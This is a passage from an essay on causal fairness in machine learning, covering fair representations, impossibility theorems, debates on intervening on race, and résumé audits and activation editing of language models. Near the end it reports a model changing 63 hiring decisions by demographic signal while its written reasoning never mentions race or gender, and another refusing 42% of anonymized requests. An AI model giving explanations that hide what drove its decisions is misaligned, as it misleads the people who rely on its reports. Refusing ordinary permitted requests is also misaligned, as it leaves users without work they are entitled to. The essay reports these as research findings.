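Parikh and colleagues conclude that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. They are right that it is insufficient if fairness means equalized odds or calibration and outcome rates differ between groups. Whether it is undesirable depends partly on whether the recorded outcomes are correct. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer independence to independence within outcome classes, but biased records can be a reason. In the earlier example of biased police records, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds for the recorded crimes can reproduce the police's bias, and demographic parity is the matching criterion.

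The experiments did not estimate the effect of an intervention on A, so they do not affect the causal equivalence. If A is unconfounded, it has no total effect on a representation that is independent of it, however badly that representation predicts. A small equalized-odds gap does not show that A's effect on the predictions is small, because an accurate encoder trained for independence within outcome classes may carry a large effect of race on repayment into its predictions.

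They do separate the two ideas in their discussion. A model can ignore a patient's group when everything else stays fixed, yet give different predictions on average to groups with different rates of disease. Making the average predictions match may require treating similar patients from different groups differently, which was the rejected applicant's complaint about the savings encoder.

### Removing information without doing harm

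*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fair representation must discard some information the task needs if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The distributions are the same when researchers split one dataset at random.

They divide a medical image into disease features, X_D, and sensitive features, X_A, such as skin pigmentation. A dataset is biased if X_A helps to predict the label even when X_D is known. They then define two goals:

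- A fair representation is effective if it removes information about A that ordinary training would have kept.
- It is harmless if, on the test data, it contains as much information about the label as the whole image does.

They assume that ordinary training keeps the sensitive features X_A only if those features help prediction, so fair training can be effective only if the training data are biased. They also argue that a fair encoder must ignore X_A, so fair training can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased. If the training and test data have the same distribution, fair training cannot be both effective and harmless.

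A fair encoder can use X_A to cancel the influence of A, so it does not always have to ignore X_A. Suppose A and the label Y are independent fair coins, X_D = Y xor A and X_A = A. The encoder Z = X_D xor X_A recovers Y exactly and is independent of A. It is harmless, and it is also effective if ordinary training would have kept both features.

The conclusion still holds when the groups have different outcome rates and the input reveals A. If Z is harmless, then among people with the same Z, knowing their group does not help predict Y. If Z also had the same distribution in both groups, the groups would have the same outcome rate, which contradicts the assumption that their rates differ. The harm may still not show up in yes-or-no decisions. In the example with strong and weak credit records, Z loses information about repayment without causing any extra errors at the lender's threshold.

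Jones and colleagues ran 660 training runs on five collections of medical images. When the training and test data came from the same unaltered collection, adversarial training left accuracy roughly unchanged or reduced it. They then damaged one group's training data and tested on undamaged data. In separate runs, they blurred half of that group's images of patients with the disease, deleted half of those patients, or relabelled half of them as healthy. Adversarial training raised accuracy for that group only in the blurring runs, and only where the images clearly revealed a patient's group.

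Medical images vary widely in how clearly they show a patient's sex. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports that a classifier's AUC for recognizing sex was 0.64 on retinal photographs and 0.99 on one collection of chest X-rays. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that helped with X-rays will help with retinal photographs.

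### Accuracy in an unbiased population

If the test data share the bias of the training data, a model can gain accuracy by reproducing that bias. Anthis and Veitch ask instead which predictor would be most accurate in an unbiased target population.

Suppose the two racial groups, A = 0 and A = 1, are the same size, half of each would repay, and race has no effect on repayment. The lender's files omit half of the repayers with A = 1 and half of the defaulters with A = 0. In the files, 67% of people with A = 0 repay, and 33% of those with A = 1 do. Using race improves predictions in the files but makes them worse in the population, where race is unrelated to repayment.

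Anthis and Veitch prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the biased data can be the most accurate predictor of any kind in the target population. They keep the assumptions described earlier, that nothing confounds A and that its association with the outcome is purely spurious. The association must also come from one of two kinds of selection:

- selection on the predictors
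- selection on the outcome, provided that the overall share of positive outcomes is the same in the data and the target. (In the example, it is 50% in both.)

In such a target population, race and anything it affects add no information about the outcome beyond the features that race does not affect, so the best predictor uses only those features. The two conditions ensure that the biased data still show the correct relationship between those features and the outcome.

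This is compatible with the error bound, which applies to predictors with equal approval rates in the files. In the example, a perfect predictor would be counterfactually fair, but it would approve 67% of one group in the files and 33% of the other.

The Adult experiment described earlier also measured accuracy, in per cent:

| Bias added | Ordinary, biased data | Counterfactually fair, biased data | Ordinary, target | Counterfactually fair, target | Trained on the target |
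|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Selection on the predictors | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| Measurement error | 82.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 86.7 |

With selection on the outcome, the fair predictor was 1.6 points worse than the ordinary one in the biased data and about 1 point better in the target. With selection on the predictors, the two were practically identical, so that case is a weak test. The theorem does not cover measurement error, because the training data then contain the wrong outcomes. The fair predictor still did better than the ordinary one under measurement error, but it fell well short of a model trained on correct outcomes.

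For many lenders, the assumption of a purely spurious association will be false. If employers pay one group less, and lower pay makes loans harder to repay, race affects repayment in the whole population as well as in the files. The lender could still choose an imaginary population without pay discrimination as its target. Jones and Glocker allow for such hypothetical targets, and call the fairest model the one that would perform best if all unfair causal pathways were removed. But the lender lends to the existing population, so it would bear the cost of any defaults the model failed to predict.

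### Policies that nobody prefers

A decision-maker may have goals besides accuracy. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college that wants more graduates and a more diverse student body. They simulated 100,000 applicants, whose race and test scores the college could see, and found the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. For every definition, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

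They prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants. The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and some definitions based on what would happen to applicants if the college admitted them. Under counterfactual fairness, the simulated college had to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of score. The encoder in the earlier example of income bands had to be constant for the same reason.

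The theorem assumes that decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants of the same race, although they may differ in how much they value diversity. For counterfactual fairness, it also assumes that the values an applicant would have to the college under each race have a joint density, so one value cannot determine the other. When the college sees only a single score, this excludes every model in which people keep their rank. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if race changes everyone's score by the same constant, setting the two groups' thresholds that far apart is fair, but they think such uniform effects are rare.

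The part of the theorem that covers effects of race also requires the fairness criterion to distinguish at least two kinds of applicant by their recorded characteristics. It therefore does not cover a criterion that only requires race to have zero total effect across the whole population. Suppose race is unconfounded and the college admits the top 20% of each group. Race then has no total effect on admission, and the policy selects the best applicants within each group, as every efficient policy must. If the disadvantaged group has lower scores, there may be no other policy that produces both more graduates and more diversity.

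The policies that do better than the causally fair ones generally set a separate threshold for each race, which may count as disparate treatment. The policies are also compared only on graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks an applicant's race should make no difference to the decision might accept fewer graduates and less diversity.

### When the population changes

A data owner that sells representations cannot control whom its customers apply them to. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Any head that approves some people and rejects others will approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population made up of people like these two, it approves all of one group and none of the other. Only a constant representation avoids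 this.

They give the example of a representation built from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, which a bank branch then uses for 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, a head that approves half of one group will approve about half of the other, whatever their sizes. Parity fails when the mix of people within a group changes, for instance if the branch attracts better-paid applicants from one group.

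Equalized odds is even harder to guarantee, because it depends on the task. Lechner and colleagues consider two different outcomes in the same population. If a representation allows perfect prediction of both, someone deciding about the second outcome can use a head that perfectly predicts the first. Every head can therefore satisfy equalized odds on both tasks only if each outcome satisfies it when treated as a prediction of the other. They show that this requires the groups to have equal success rates on both tasks.

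These proofs allow any change of population, however unlikely. Parikh and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the share of positive outcomes in each group shifts but the distribution of features among people with the same group and outcome stays the same. They trained encoders on data with equal outcome rates across groups and tested them as the rates moved apart. For encoders trained for independence, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. For those trained for independence within outcome classes, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Changing how common each outcome is does not affect this second kind of invariance, which depends only on comparisons between people with the same outcome.

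The two causal forms of invariance also differ in whether they still hold in a new population where the distribution of the noise U changes but the equations, including Z = g(A, U), stay the same. Counterfactual invariance means that g(0, u) and g(1, u) differ only on a set of u values with probability zero, so it still holds if that set has probability zero in the new population. Interventional invariance may fail, because whether g(0, U) and g(1, U) have the same distribution can depend on how common each value of u is.

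In the example Z = A xor U, race has no total effect when U is a fair coin. If U = 1 for 70% of applicants in a new population, then Z = 1 for 70% of them under do(A = 0) and 30% under do(A = 1). The encoder and the effect of race on each individual are unchanged, but if a head approves applicants with Z = 1, race now has a total effect of 40 percentage points on the approval rate.

If Z is not counterfactually invariant, some change of this kind will always reveal it. Suppose race changes Z for a positive share of applicants. Then we can label the two races a and b and choose a set S of values so that a positive share of applicants have Z in S when their race is set to a and outside S when it is set to b. In a population of only these applicants, a head that approves those with Z in S would approve everyone when race is set to a and no one when it is set to b. Z is therefore counterfactually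 invariant exactly when it is interventionally invariant in every population the lender could form by changing how common the existing kinds of applicant are.

Even a counterfactually invariant representation can lose demographic parity, because an advertising campaign can make U depend on race. Counterfactual invariance can also fail when the equations change. In the rent example, effects along different paths cancelled only until one of them changed size.

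## Intervening on race or sex: the person, the signal and the model's input

A rejected applicant who asks what the lender would have decided had their race been different could have several changes in mind. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, observes that the difficulty with intervening on race is often not that no intervention exists but that there are too many, each with its own effects. The expression do(A = a) could mean that:

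- the applicant belongs to group a from birth
- the person who decides perceives the applicant as a member of group a
- the text that a model receives contains a name or pronoun typical of group a.

Take the earlier applicant with A = 1, who earns 45 (in thousands of dollars) but would have earned 55 with A = 0. Suppose a loan officer interviews the applicant, gives a rating of 6 out of 10, and fills in the box for race on the form. The officer would have given a 7 to someone they took to have A = 0. The applicant's name is common in group 1 and rare in group 0. Four encoders would return the following:

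| Encoder returns | As filed | Other race from birth | Officer perceives other race | Other name in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| Interview rating | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Income, plus 10 if the box says group 1 | 55 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| 1 if the name is common in group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Income is an effect of race only if race changes from birth. The interview rating is also an effect of perceived race, but not of a name that someone swaps after the interview. The encoder that adds 10 makes the usual correction for counterfactual fairness. Its result stays the same if race changes from birth, but not if only the officer's perception changes. In that case the correction disappears while the income stays at 45. None of the four encoders passes every test, though one that returned the district of birth would.

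A vendor could therefore truthfully report that swapping names has no effect on the income encoder, and an applicant could still be right that being born into group 1 lowered their Z by 10. Weinberger thinks that a job candidate rejected last week is presumably not asking what would have happened had she been another race her whole life, since she might then never have applied for that job. But someone who objects to lenders passing on the effects of pay discrimination is asking something close to that.

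### Are race and sex separate from their effects?

The lender's causal model treats race and income as separate variables joined by an arrow. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects this way of defining discrimination, which requires comparing units that are identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created racial categories, and that the signs of race affect how people interpret someone's other traits. Two candidates with the same record but different races may therefore not be "otherwise identical" as the comparison requires. Modelling race as an isolated treatment reduces it to signs such as skin colour, which is a mistake for anyone who believes that race is socially constructed.

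Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the objection at modularity, the assumption that we can replace one equation in a causal model and leave the others as they are. Their example is a graph with arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. If the graph were modular, all Catholics could attend Saturday services at a synagogue instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this practice and belief are constituents of Catholicism, as hydrogen atoms are constituents of water, so removing one leaves something else.

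They say the same of the Berkeley admissions graph, in which sex causes department choice. In their view, the perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in our society, so the arrow connects a thing to part of itself. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass and an individual woman can choose mathematics, but their claim is about the categories, which these exceptions don't change.

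If they are right, invariance is still equivalent to a zero total effect in the model, but the model may not describe race or sex. This problem is especially serious for path-specific effects, because they require changing sex while department choice responds as if sex had not changed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) raises the related worry that there may be no firm boundary between what constitutes race, which a test should vary, and what is causally distinct from race, which a test should hold fixed.

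### Causes that nobody can manipulate

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) defends using do(A = a) for variables that nobody can set directly. The expression describes an ideal change to A alone, so it doesn't matter how anyone might bring it about. We can change the pressure in a tyre only through its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, but we can still ask how pressure affects the ride. Sex counts as a cause because other variables, such as height, respond to it.

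Such effects can also be useful. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) considers a policy that raises X by a units, where each unit of X raises Y by b. If the policy affects Y only through X, its effect is ab. An estimate of b near zero therefore rules out every policy that works only through X, even if nobody can set X directly. Claims about do(x) can also be tested indirectly. For example, if a model implies that two sets of variables are each sufficient for adjustment, adjusting for either should give the same estimate.

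This deals with the complaint that nobody can change an applicant's race. It does not answer Kohler-Hausmann, who sets that complaint aside and calls her objection theoretical rather than practical. Tyre pressure is clearly distinct from a bumpy ride, but it is disputed whether sex is distinct from its supposed effects. The argument from usefulness is also weaker for race than for cholesterol, since few policies work by changing anyone's race.

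### Perceptions and signals

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceived traits instead of actual ones. Greiner explains in a short post, *Timing Is Everything*, that the treatment then naturally begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. This timing determines what to hold fixed. The applicant's income and schooling precede the loan officer's perception, so they are background, while the interview rating follows it and may be an effect.

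A drawback of the rule is that it leaves out earlier discrimination because, as Weinberger points out, an employer's perception of a candidate today cannot explain why the candidate has their qualifications. The proposal also ties discrimination to a particular decision-maker and moment, although we can tell from unequal callback rates that a firm discriminates even if we don't know who sat on its hiring committee.

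Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, object that their earlier problem also arises in the decision-maker's perception. Their example is a prosecutor who reads that police arrested someone in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A Black suspect is "expected" there and a white one is not, so the meaning of the place changes with the suspect's race even when the place is held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that every test for discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and a view of what treatment is fair, and that researchers rarely state either. They do not conclude that such tests are impossible.

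Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race down into elements, some of which a study can vary. Weinberger objects that a name on a résumé is better understood as a signal of race than as a part of it. Researchers replace the name with one the candidate might plausibly have had if their race were different. Similarly, we can test whether authenticity raises a painting's price by telling buyers that a genuine work is a forgery. The painting stays genuine, but the signal takes the value it would have had for a forgery. Changing a signal of race measures the part of race's causal effect that passes through that signal.

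This works best when there are few signals. In 2017, actors restaged a debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with the genders swapped. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fair test might have had him smile less, but then it is unclear which other gestures should also change. Weinberger accepts that claims about the effect of gender lose their clear causal meaning when the list of signals is endless. He also accepts that his method cannot separate race from class, because choosing which signals to change already presupposes a way of separating them.

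### Must everything else stay equal?

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, disputes the premise, shared by both sides, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Suppose a decision-maker could receive any file (z, v), where z is the stated race and v is the rest of the file. We can compare the responses to (1, v) and (0, v′) even if v and v′ differ. The all-else-equal effect uses the same mix of v for both races, and the within-race effect uses the mix typical of each race. Leavitt counts both as causal because each compares how the same decision-maker would respond to two files. Leavitt also shows that one randomized experiment can recover both effects. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, the within-race effect showed that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates, but the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero.

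In the lender's original figures, suppose the head approves everyone with a high income and ignores race. The possible effects on the approval rate are then:

| Comparison | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|
| Change the stated race, keep the income | 0 points |
| Change race from birth | 10 points |
| Compare files typical of each race | 28 points |

The last figure is the observed gap. If v contains everything else the encoder receives, and we weight files by their frequency in each group, then Z is independent of race exactly when race has no within-race effect on any head. This holds even if the district of birth influences both race and income, because the comparison treats the district's consequences as traits that go with race. But the comparison concerns how a decision rule responds to two kinds of file, so an applicant who wants to know how race affected their own income still needs the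 model that gave 10 points.

### Why résumé audits are unconfounded

A résumé audit avoids most of these difficulties by studying the effect of the name. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded Black or white, and compared the callback rates. Because the name is assigned at random, it is independent of the rest of the résumé and of everything about the employer, and is therefore unconfounded. An output is then independent of the name if and only if the name has no total effect on that output. This conclusion requires no causal model of neighbourhoods, schools or pay.

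A language model allows a stronger test. Researchers can give it the same résumé under both names and observe both outputs, which is impossible when the intervention is on a person's race. They can therefore count the résumés for which the decision changes, including changes in opposite directions that would cancel out in an average. If the model's answers vary between runs, they also need to repeat identical requests to see how many changes are due to chance.

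Assigning names at random does not ensure that they signal only race, because each name keeps its other associations. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, note that names also convey education, income and citizenship. Names can suggest age too, because they go in and out of fashion. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records and a survey to choose names that people would associate with the intended race, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that failed the survey. These checks confirm that the chosen names signal race but do not rule out other signals.

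Different signals of the same attribute can also give different results. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models with gendered names, and separately with neutral names followed by pronouns. For two of the models, the pay gap between men and women was about twice as large with pronouns as with names. The effect of sex on these models therefore depends on how the text conveys it.

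An audit also excludes any effect of group membership on the rest of the résumé, since both versions list the same work history and education. In effect, this treats work history and education as resolving variables. A model that does not take the name as input passes automatically, no matter how much its scores reflect unequal schooling.

### Audits of language models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models that pass a simple audit also pass a more realistic one. The models were given real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and were asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. When the prompts gave little other context, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points in the four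 open-weight models.

Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture to the prompt. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates and reached 12 points. Finding that the name has no effect in one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has none in another, even with the same model and résumés.

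The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, without ever mentioning race or gender in its written reasoning.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues adapted the test to Japan in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (June 2026). They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored each candidate for two roles under three conditions, which took 43,200 requests. On a scale of 1 to 10, female names raised the score by 0.162 points on average. Llama 3.3 was the only model without a statistically significant effect in the ordinary condition.

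An instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. The filter replaced names with a placeholder, which also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of requests.

In November, Keita and colleagues reported a much larger audit that found a gap in the opposite direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, acting as either a recruiter or a senior human-resources expert, estimated salaries, recommended jobs and wrote short assessments. The design required 1,490,400 requests. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

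The male and female versions differed not only in name but also in honorifics, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic", so this is not the effect of a name alone. On 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues separated the header (name, honorific and pronouns) from the descriptions. With the descriptions held fixed, the male header raised salary estimates in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where detectable, its effect accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimates in all eight cases.

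Whether to count the descriptions depends on the intervention. They are not effects of the name, but if people describe men and women differently, they are effects of sex from birth and belong in a within-group comparison. The size of such an effect would depend on how often real résumés use these words. The experiment cannot be used to estimate it, because Keita and colleagues drew most of the wording from lists generated by a language model and gave every man the male-coded kind.

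The audits also measured different outputs. Gerszberg and colleagues found that older models were generally more likely to hire women but tended to offer them less pay. A lender that checked only approvals could therefore miss an effect on loan size. The 2026 audits did not include the strongest models available at the end of that year, so their figures may not apply to those models.

### Editing the model's internal representation

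Instructions left the name in the model's representation and asked the model not to use it. Karvonen and Marks also changed the representation itself. A language model turns each piece of text into lists of numbers, called activations, at a series of layers. For each layer, they:

1. averaged the activations separately for two groups, such as texts with Black-associated and white-associated names
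2. subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction u
3. found b, the midpoint between the two group averages along u
4. moved every new activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. They made the same kind of edit for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text. In the realistic settings, the remaining gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma-3.

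The edit also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced this gap even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from a separate, artificial dataset, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. In that respect, the edit is closer to changing perceived race than to changing a name.

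Karvonen and Marks swapped the names again after the edit, so their results show that the edit removed most of the name's average effect on interview decisions in the settings they tested. But a small average gap is weak evidence that the name has little effect on decisions about individual résumés or on the outputs of other heads.

The edit may not even remove all linear information about race. It gives all activations the same position along u, but the two groups' averages can still differ in other directions. Suppose they differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. After the edit, they still differ by about −0.35 in one coordinate and 1.41 in the other, so a linear classifier could recover some information about race. Perfect linear erasure requires the averages to be equal. Even then, a non-linear classifier might recover some information, as neural probes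 did from the image representations described earlier.

Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to neutralize the influence of race and gender on decisions, not necessarily to erase the concepts. That may be enough for an employer that uses the edited model only for the interview decisions it has tested. A company that sold the edited activations for others to build on would have no assurance that race and gender did not influence the decisions its customers made with them.
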